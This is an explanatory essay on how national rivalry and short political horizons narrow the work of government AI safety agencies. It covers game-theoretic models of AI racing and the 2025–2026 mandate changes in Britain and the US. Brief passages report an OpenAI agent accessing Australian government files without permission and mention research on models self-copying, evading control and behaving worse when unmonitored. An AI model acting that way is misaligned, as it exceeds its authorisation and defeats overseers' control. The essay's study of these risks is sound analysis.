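# How national security priorities and short political horizons can undermine government AI safety agencies

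## What government AI safety agencies do and whom they serve

An AI safety agency is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same month. The British agency grew out of a taskforce that had started work that April, according to the OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar, often with British help.

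The British body (the UK institute) was founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body (the US center) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

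These agencies mostly study frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Their best-known activity is pre-deployment testing, in which they examine a model before its developer releases it.

| Body, with name at founding | Founded | Parent | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Government decision; no power to compel access |
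| US: AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) | November 2023 | Commerce Department, within NIST | Government decision; voluntary agreements with developers |
| EU: AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; enforcement powers under the EU AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Economy ministry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision |
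| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government designation of an existing university centre |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Government programme |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Science ministry, through a state research institute | Government decision, later the AI Basic Act |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission |
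| China: China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single ministry; a network of research institutes | No statute |

The EU AI Office has legal powers that hardly any of the other agencies can match. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself, impose fines and, as a last resort, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The UK institute cannot require a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. The US center also works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

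Governments do sometimes block a model, but by other means. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic, a leading American developer, from offering its Fable 5 and Mythos models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban nearly three weeks later, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the ban was a Commerce Department export restriction. So Lutnick had the power to halt a release, while the testers in his department could only contribute their findings.

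Most of the agencies are also small. The US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The UK institute is the exception. AISI's *About* page, from the first half of 2026, lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The autumn 2026 Budget provided another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* by techUK, an industry association.

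### Four kinds of work

An agency's other activities rely on its testing of AI models. The developer gives the agency's staff access to a model, and they set it tasks with clear conditions for success and count how often it succeeds. Staff may ask for a version with its safeguards turned off to find out the worst the model can do.

For its hardest cyber test so far, for example, the UK institute spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research to steal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The designers had not planted a way in, so the model had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to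 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The network had no human defenders, and the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The institute itself called the result a lower bound on the models' abilities, because they had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before. These readings are compatible, since Haigh was talking about live targets with people watching them, while the institute was talking about what the models can do.

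Agencies also do research that isn't tied to a particular model release. The UK institute's topics include how to oversee a somewhat misaligned system (one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended) and whether models can copy themselves or evade control. It has published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* and funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants.

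AISI recently studied how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters for policy because it limits how long safeguards on a closed model can restrict access to its abilities. After a few months, people can download an open model with comparable abilities and remove its safeguards.

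Agencies turn their findings into voluntary guidance and standards for developers. The US center, for instance, has issued key practices from NIST on how companies should prepare for and respond to incidents during the training and evaluation of their models. Agencies can also spread a standard less formally, through software. The UK institute gives away its evaluation framework, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use it.

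Fourth, the agencies work with other governments. An early example, listed among NIST's announcements, is a joint pre-deployment test that the US and UK agencies ran when both still had "safety" in their names. Two teams examining the same unreleased model can check each other's results, and neither has to build every test itself. An international network now links the agencies for the same purpose.

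### One government at the top

All this work benefits people in many countries, but each agency answers to one government. In the UK, a reorganisation in July 2026 moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department closest to the Prime Minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, an official fact sheet). In November, the institute's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

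The institute's government page, *AI Security Institute*, still describes a fairly international mission of equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes a more domestic mission of gathering evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe.

The American center's mandate shows more clearly that it serves the United States and its industry. NIST makes the center industry's main point of contact in the US government. It also asks the center to assess "adversary" systems, represent US interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. The center can still do good safety work under this mandate, and some of the assigned work, such as looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, plainly is safety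 work.

### When national and global goals agree, and when they do not

National security priorities are to protect one state from attack and to keep or gain an advantage over its rivals. Global safety goals are to reduce the risk of AI severely harming people anywhere, whichever country built the system.

The definition of national security priorities covers both protection and advantage over other states. Many countries can become better protected at once, but one state can gain advantage only if another loses it. A technique that made every country equally safer would be a great success for global safety but would give no state an advantage. By that second measure, it would be a loss for a state that had hoped to keep the technique to itself.

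The goals coincide when an agency tests whether a model would help terrorists build a biological weapon, because an official who cares only about American lives would order the same test as one who cares about everyone's. NIST names biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity as the risks the US center should focus on. If the center's scientists find that a model gives dangerous help and the developer repairs the safeguards, customers get the safer model in every country where the company sells it. Preventing terrorists from making a pathogen also protects people in other countries, because the pathogen could spread across borders.

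National security and public safety priorities diverge when a risk has no foreign enemy behind it. The main example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes this as one of the first known cases of an AI agent going rogue and hacking a public agency. The developer was American and the victim was an ally, so a security service that sorts threats by hostile state would have had trouble classifying the incident. The remedies are tighter controls and slower releases, which would restrict a company that its home government may regard as a national asset.

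A national agency can work on risks other than foreign threats. The UK institute lists control and autonomy among its research topics, and the US center's guidance on incidents in training deals with accidents at American developers, not foreign attacks. But a government that judges its agency by how it handles threats from abroad has no particular reason to ask for this work, or to notice when it stops.

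The goals conflict when a safety finding would also help a rival. Suppose an agency discovers a way around the safeguards of a model that hospitals in forty countries use. Warning the hospitals would let them protect themselves, but it would also show hostile hackers the method. Or suppose the agency's researchers find a better way to keep powerful AI agents under control. Publishing it would make every developer's systems safer, including those of a rival state, which could then deploy its agents sooner and with more confidence.

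In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute in the UK, a close ally, until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report.

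The official's reasoning deserves to be taken seriously. A model that finds holes in networks is most useful to whoever uses it first. A delay may also serve the global goal, because publishing a flaw before anybody has fixed it can hurt people everywhere. But if the finding stays secret after the holes are closed, protection from that flaw no longer explains the secrecy. The remaining reasons are keeping an advantage or a worry that the finding would help attackers in some other way, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

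A single test can involve more than one of these relations. Knowing that a model can break into a hardened network helps defenders in all countries, but details of the exact steps it took could also help attackers.

### What counts as failure

An agency fails, in the sense used here, when it continues to exist but stops serving the global goal. It may keep its staff, website and budget while its work no longer lowers the risk for anyone outside its own country, or lowers it only by accident.

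The test of whom an AI safety agency serves is whether it makes people safer in countries that have no such agency. Its publications and budget are poor guides to this. The US center has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why, ABC News reports. That looks bad, but users in other countries still benefit if staff pass their findings to developers and the developers act on them. The UK institute's extra £120 million came in a package of more than £415 million for AI security, but an agency's budget could grow every year while it drops all research that doesn't involve an adversary.

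The British government said during the September dispute that these risks "do not stop at national borders". If that is true, an agency that neglects the global goal will in time fail its own taxpayers as well. One can reasonably object that it is unfair to judge an agency by that goal when one country's taxpayers fund it and its job is to protect them, but this is hard to reconcile with the government's statement.

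Governments may let this happen even if they share the risk, partly because they are racing, which means cutting precautions to reach a capability before a rival. A state may race without wanting to because of a security dilemma, in which the steps it takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The way out would be a credible commitment, a promise that others can expect to be kept after the incentives or the people in office change, but elected governments find such promises hard to make.

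Six pressures can make an agency more likely to fail: rivalry between states, a mandate that narrows to threats against one nation, secrecy about models and test results, weaker cooperation with other agencies, the short horizons of electoral politics, and leadership turnover.

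## How rivalry between states makes caution costly

When a government makes its AI developers slow down for safety, its own companies bear the cost while people everywhere share the benefit. If it also has a rival, it may fear that the rival will use the time to get ahead. The argument for hurrying grows out of that fear, and it is short:

1. The state that first builds sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage over the others.
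2. Precautions cost time.
3. The rival will not wait.
4. So each state should hurry.

Both sides can reason this way at once, and neither has to be aggressive to do so.

The argument for racing depends mostly on the claim that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. People who make it are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* in order to attack it. In their account, AGI would automate most labour, including research, so its owner's economy and technology would pull away from everyone else's, and military superiority would follow. The owner would then have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate every other state. Without such a prize, they point out, "race" is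 the wrong word. Countries also compete over economic growth, but that contest has no finish line, and a country that falls behind can catch up.

Some precautions take much longer than others. An agency can run some tests while the developer is still finishing the product, without delaying anyone. Holding a model back until researchers understand why it misbehaves could take months, and nobody can say in advance how many. A government racing a rival state therefore sees little drawback to an AI safety agency until the agency finds a problem.

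The claim that a rival state will not wait is a guess about the rival's decision, which may depend on what one's own state does. International relations scholars have studied this problem since long before AI was advanced enough for states to compete over it.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no higher authority enforces agreements between states. He borrows a story from Rousseau about men hunting a stag. If they all stay at their posts they eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves only if he suspects that someone else is about to. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because the others will take it as a sign that he is about to leave himself.

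States have a harder time than the hunters. A government that is content today cannot guarantee that it or its successors will stay content. Many of the steps that make one state safer also make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but before the First World War, a British navy large enough to keep the country's shipping lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The British correctly saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked that Germany saw their fleet in much the same way.

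According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can watch what its rival does before responding, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead. One supporter argued, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage have the same reason not to wait.

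Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its models are for. It is still unclear whether AI will end up favouring attackers or defenders in cyberspace.

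### One game with two sets of beliefs

A simple game shows how much states' choices depend on what they believe. Suppose two states each choose between Careful and Fast. A state that wins alone gets 10, and the loser gets −4. If both are careful, they share the outcome, which is worth 6 to each. If both are fast, each has an even chance of winning or losing, worth 3 on average. In a catastrophe both lose 100, whichever state caused it. These numbers are made up, and the game is meant to show how the best choice changes as they change.

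Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both states are careful, 5% when one is fast and 10% when both are. A state that is fast against a careful rival has a 95% chance of a payoff of 10 and a 5% chance of −100, so its expected payoff is 4.5. The rest of the middle column below is calculated the same way. In the right-hand column, the states believe the risk is only 2% when one is fast and 4% when both are.

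| What the states do | Payoffs with risks of 1%, 5% and 10% | Payoffs with risks of 1%, 2% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4.94 each | 4.94 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4.5 for the fast state, −8.8 for the careful one | 7.8 for the fast state, −5.92 for the careful one |
| Both fast | −7.3 each | −1.12 each |

With the higher risks, a state does best by matching its rival. Being careful raises its payoff by 0.44 if the rival is careful (from 4.5 to 4.94) but lowers it by 1.5 if the rival is fast (from −7.3 to −8.8). Care is therefore the better choice only if the rival is at least 77% likely to be careful. This is again a stag hunt, in which both states like mutual care best but either may abandon it for fear that the other will.

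With the lower risks, a state does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 rather than 4.94 if the rival is careful, and −1.12 rather than −5.92 if the rival is fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states end up with −1.12, though each would get 4.94 if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, since a state that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by being fast. Jervis notes that players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely can treat it much like a stag hunt. But this helps little in a race for a decisive advantage, because the winner does not have to play again.

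The two columns differ only in what the states believe about risk. With these payoffs, the game changes when the believed risk from one state racing alone reaches about 4.6%. If that risk stays at 5% while the believed risk from both racing rises above about 11.5%, being careful becomes the better choice even if the rival races. AI safety agencies exist to produce evidence about risk, and trusted evidence can change which game the states are playing even if neither government becomes friendlier.

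Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe to anywhere near a percentage point. An agency can show that a particular model does a particular dangerous thing, and how often, but officials then have to judge what that implies about catastrophe, and two governments may judge very differently. If the evidence convinces only one of them of the higher risks, both will still race, because the unconvinced state will move fast regardless and the convinced one, expecting this, loses less by doing the same. Accurate evidence can also encourage a race. An agency that showed the risks really were 2% and 4% would be confirming that each state is individually better off moving fast.

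The harm from losing also matters. If the risks stay at 5% and 10% but the harm from losing rises from 4 to 50, because the winner can dominate the loser permanently, caution is the better choice only when a state is 98% sure that its rival will also be cautious. If the harm is only 2, being 53% sure is enough. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on whether coming second would be a disappointment or would end a country's independence.

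### When knowing more makes a race worse

So far, better information has seemed to help states escape the race, at least when it shows that the risks are high. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e*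 = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster when each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

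A team that knows nothing can slightly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety, but this also makes disaster slightly more likely if it wins. With these values the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams stay fully safe. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, because it cannot hope to win otherwise. When everything is public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is and sets its safety level to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

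Less enmity lowers the risk considerably. At *e* = 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 19% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when all capabilities are public. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams at full enmity, it is 60% even when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is always lowest under this complete ignorance, but it isn't always highest when everything is public. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low (*e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5), the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need for an agreement.

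In one model, the competing teams know exactly how precautions affect risk and are unsure only about who is ahead. In the worked game, the uncertainty is about the risk. This is why the two kinds of information can have opposite effects: evidence that speed is dangerous makes a hurried victory worth less to everybody, while evidence that the rival is close raises the reward for taking fewer precautions.

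Real test results tend to reveal both a model's dangers and its capabilities. When the UK institute reported that an OpenAI model had broken through the institute's hardest simulated network, it gave every government a reason to worry about such models and told America's rivals how good the leading American model was. The institute's finding that the best Chinese open models are catching up with closed models is close to a public measurement of the lead. In the Armstrong model, that sort of news makes the leader less careful. So an agency can't assume that publishing accurate results always makes the world safer.

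### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the argument about racing became a public dispute, most notably through a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also wanted federal guardrails on frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. The heads of two leading American developers were therefore asking for limits on their own industry.

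President Trump refused, and in a September post he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. According to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, his reasons were that Chinese companies might gain from an American slowdown and that federal police and prosecutors can handle anyone who misuses AI. The second reason doesn't cover loss of control, where there may be no criminal to arrest.

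Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued against letting other countries get ahead in AI shortly before and after Trump put him in charge of a White House task force on the technology. Asked about a pause, he told CNBC that other countries are continuing to develop AI and said, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports. He told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." He added that coming second increases the dangers from America's adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet, and that the leading country is better placed to deal with them.

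Clayton weighs an American pause against continued work abroad but doesn't consider a joint slowdown, although Washington and Beijing had agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 with a similar omission. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was considering whether Britain should build a railway towards the Persian border. He examined what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither did. Clayton may well think a joint slowdown is impossible, but that would be a claim about China that needs its own evidence.

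Clayton also seems to doubt that precautions would slow AI development much. He told CNBC that when aviation came to America, the country promoted the industry and safety at the same time, and that he wants the same for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If he is right, a country can be both first and careful, which weakens the argument for racing. But no government expected the first good airliner to give its owner lasting power over everyone else, so a few more months of testing risked little. Clayton's own warning about not being first implies that a similar delay would matter with AI.

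After his task force's first meeting, Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). An American lead over North Korea would probably survive a long testing period. A lead of a few months over Chinese developers might not, so the United States faces a real choice between speed and caution only in its race with China.

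The administration was also divided. David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as Trump's chief AI adviser, backed the developers' warnings and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. That is a fair criticism of executives who call for a slowdown while pushing ahead. But a company that slows down alone can be overtaken by its competitors, just as a state can, and the worked game shows why the company might want a rule that binds its competitors too.

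Washington will still accept some delays. In June, it kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks. It will stop a particular model over a particular danger, but it refuses to slow the industry as a whole. Clayton has also said that America must "lead responsibly", and Asianet Newsable reports that a presidential advisory council will study the risks with the help of Nobel laureates. The 2026 dispute shows that senior officials use the racing argument in earnest, but it is weaker evidence that they would cut a specific precaution because of it.

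### The best case for being first

The stronger argument for speed is that a lead makes caution possible, not that safety is a luxury. The Armstrong model supports it. When capabilities are public, a leader who is far enough ahead takes full precautions, while a leader with a close rival takes very few. On this view, a country should build up its lead early and use it to take precautions when the most dangerous systems arrive, because slowing down now would only let rivals catch up.

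Three further arguments in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strengthen the case. AGI that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and raise living standards, so each year of delay would deprive people of those benefits. Safety research may also need frontier models, since results from weaker systems often don't apply to stronger ones and capable models could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Finally, AI may soon speed up its own development, in which case a small lead could quickly become a very large one, and nobody would want to be behind.

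Some people would add that who wins matters to the whole world. If a liberal democracy is less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse overwhelming power, even someone who values every human life equally could want the democracy to gain that power first. In that case, protecting the democracy's national security would also serve global safety.

This strategy needs someone, such as an AI safety agency, to tell the leader when to pause and use up its lead. It also needs a government that will listen. After years of hearing that second place means disaster, officials would have to stop on the word of a small technical office, just when winning seemed closest. The model leaves out this difficulty because it assigns each team's capability at random and assumes that the size of a team's lead is easy to see.

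### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of this but argue that racing is a bad idea even for the likely winner. Their objection most relevant to the agencies is that racing can leave little point in testing. They use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the abilities of a developer's AI stay below the level the developer can handle safely. Testing shows how close the AI is to that level, but the developer must also be able to hold back when the AI is about to reach it. If racing has made holding back impossible, there is little point in knowing that a system is unsafe, and an agency could do flawless work without preventing any harm.

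They also answer the claim that safety research needs frontier models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI systems that do research might make up for some of the lost time, but competition would push both them and human researchers towards making systems more capable. Even if an AI obeyed its makers, a group could seize it and misuse it, or a rival that feared permanent defeat could start a war to avoid that outcome. A race also leaves less time to negotiate laws and treaties against these dangers.

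Perhaps no single step in AI would give a state a decisive advantage over a rival only one step behind. The leader might need a much larger gap, such as being at level 30 while the rival is still at level 15, and that would be hard to maintain. Rivals can steal a model, since leading companies cannot yet keep out the best state hackers. They can also train their own systems on its answers or sabotage the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that these points are not conclusive, because AI might improve security faster than it improves theft.

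Their most important objection is that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race, so acting on the claim that the rival will not wait can make it true. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, skilled people still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who had found no good evidence that China was pursuing such a race. This evidence is now more than a year old, and a White House task force with orders to keep America in front could make it out of date, at least in Beijing's view.

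Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with payoff tables that start as a prisoner's dilemma and end as a stag hunt, the same switch that beliefs about risk produced in the worked game. At the start, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4 and mutual racing 2. By the end, restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3 and mutual racing 1. Part of the change comes from the benefits they expect from cooperation, and they don't address how likely governments are to achieve it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is much gloomier and rates AI harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also don't say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no real opponent is. In the worked game it should, since racing is worth −7.3 and holding back −8.8. Much of their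 disagreement with Clayton therefore depends on how likely China is to hold back if America does, and neither they nor Clayton have much evidence on that.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading state could also try to make losing the race less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might start a war before the United States develops such AI. By restraint, they mean limits on how a winner uses its power, so a country could practise it while developing AI as fast as it likes. Restraint could still affect the pace, because a rival that expects to survive coming second has less need to hurry. In the worked game, cutting the penalty for losing from 4 to 2 lowers the confidence a state needs to choose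 care from 77% to 53%.

A state that promises not to dominate its rivals will struggle to convince them, because any state can make that promise. Making a large sacrifice to show good intentions is little better. A state that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would gain even more from calming them than a peaceful state would, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice. Staking the country's reputation helps somewhat, since breaking a public promise would damage it, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care what others thought. Patell and Guest consider sacrifices that a state can recoup only by behaving well more promising. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that nothing of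 the kind is on the political agenda, and that an aggressor might take the chips back.

Even complete trust in a rival state's current leaders would not be enough, because voters may replace them, and the same leaders may want different things once domination is within reach. Jervis made the same point when he argued that governments cannot bind their successors, but much more is at stake with AI.

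Patell and Guest take some comfort from how little anyone knows. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is close to one, or that America would use it to destroy other states. Several partial assurances might be enough to keep a rival with such doubts from doing something desperate, even without a perfect guarantee.

The more ambitious assurances would need inspection. A rival would want to know that American models lack certain abilities or reliably refuse to use them, and that no secret data centre is training a model without those limits. Checking the models is close to what AI safety agencies already do, but a rival has little reason to believe an agency that answers to the government making the promise.

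## How a safety mandate narrows to threats against one nation

A government that thinks it is in a race can change what its AI safety agency looks for without closing the agency or cutting its budget. A new government first restates the agency's purpose, often just in a press release, because few of these agencies have a statute that would need amending. Staff then choose tests that suit the new purpose. Over time, risks that don't come from foreign actors or criminals get fewer staff and less attention.

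A safety agency's work can narrow to foreign threats through ordinary funding choices, without anyone banning a topic. Suppose one scientist wants to study whether models behave worse when there is no sign that they are being monitored, and another wants to study a new Chinese model. Both projects are useful, but the agency can fund only one. If its written purpose is to protect the country from its adversaries, the study of the Chinese model is easier to justify, because the first scientist has to explain why an accident at a domestic company threatens the nation. A serious test can take months to build, as the UK institute's simulated company network did, so a small agency makes this kind of choice only a few times a year.

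In both Britain and the United States, one party founded the agency and another restated its purpose. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK institute, and Labour renamed it seven months after winning the 2024 election. Joe Biden's administration set up the US center, and Donald Trump's administration has renamed it twice.

### What Britain changed

When the British government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to test for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's stated mission was to keep rapid advances in AI from taking "the UK and humanity" by surprise.

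Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities that matter most for national security had been rising clearly for 18 months, and that the new name suited an agency that studies weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the name was closer to what the public expects of such a body. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told the institute to test open and closed models from every country.

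Kyle presented all this as continuity in *AI Security Institute*, his statement to Parliament the same day. He said the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the staff's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. Most of the institute's effort may have gone to security, but its remit still shrank, because the launch promise had included bias.

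The institute's mandate shrank less than its name suggests. In both documents, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that danger may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. His choice to include the warning implies that he did not want the institute to work only on enemies and criminals.

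The intended beneficiaries changed more. Kyle spoke of harm to British citizens, research to share with allies, and maintaining the democratic world's lead in AI. He did not use the word "humanity", which was in the 2023 mission.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that cutting bias from the remit would leave unaddressed a range of harms to ordinary people that the government had promised to tackle. Kyle answered that other people in his department were responsible for that work. That would be a good answer if they had the AI Security Institute's great advantage, which is that developers let it examine unreleased models, but Kyle did not offer similar access to the Fairness Innovation Challenge. However, a body that studies everything from unfair hiring software to engineered pandemics may do none of it well, and leaving hiring software to someone else would not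 obviously hinder the global goal of preventing severe harm.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve frontier AI systems for defence before they were ready. The AI Security Institute was working closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and she took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence. Frontier models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf wants evaluators insulated from industry, but Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in partnerships with the leading companies. The institute has little choice about working with those companies, because it cannot compel them to give it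 access to their models.

### What America changed

In November 2023 the Commerce Department gave its new institute a broad mandate. The institute was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers facilities for studying emerging risks and known harms. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes it as an office for understanding the risks inherent to AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. Such risks can exist even when no adversary is involved.

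In June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* replaced those jobs with six tasks. They included assessing adversary systems, tracking the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and resisting foreign regulation. When assessing dangers, the center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, yet the only standards he promised to hold AI systems to were national security standards.

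| | UK institute, February 2025 | US center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Criminal misuse team; instruction to test models from any country, open or closed | Assessments of adversary systems, foreign adoption and international competition; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation; US dominance of standards |
| Kept | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; partnerships with developers | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary agreements with developers; guidelines and voluntary standards |
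| Dropped | Bias | Safety as a stated aim; authentication of AI-generated content |
| Loss of control | Named as a possible danger | Not mentioned |

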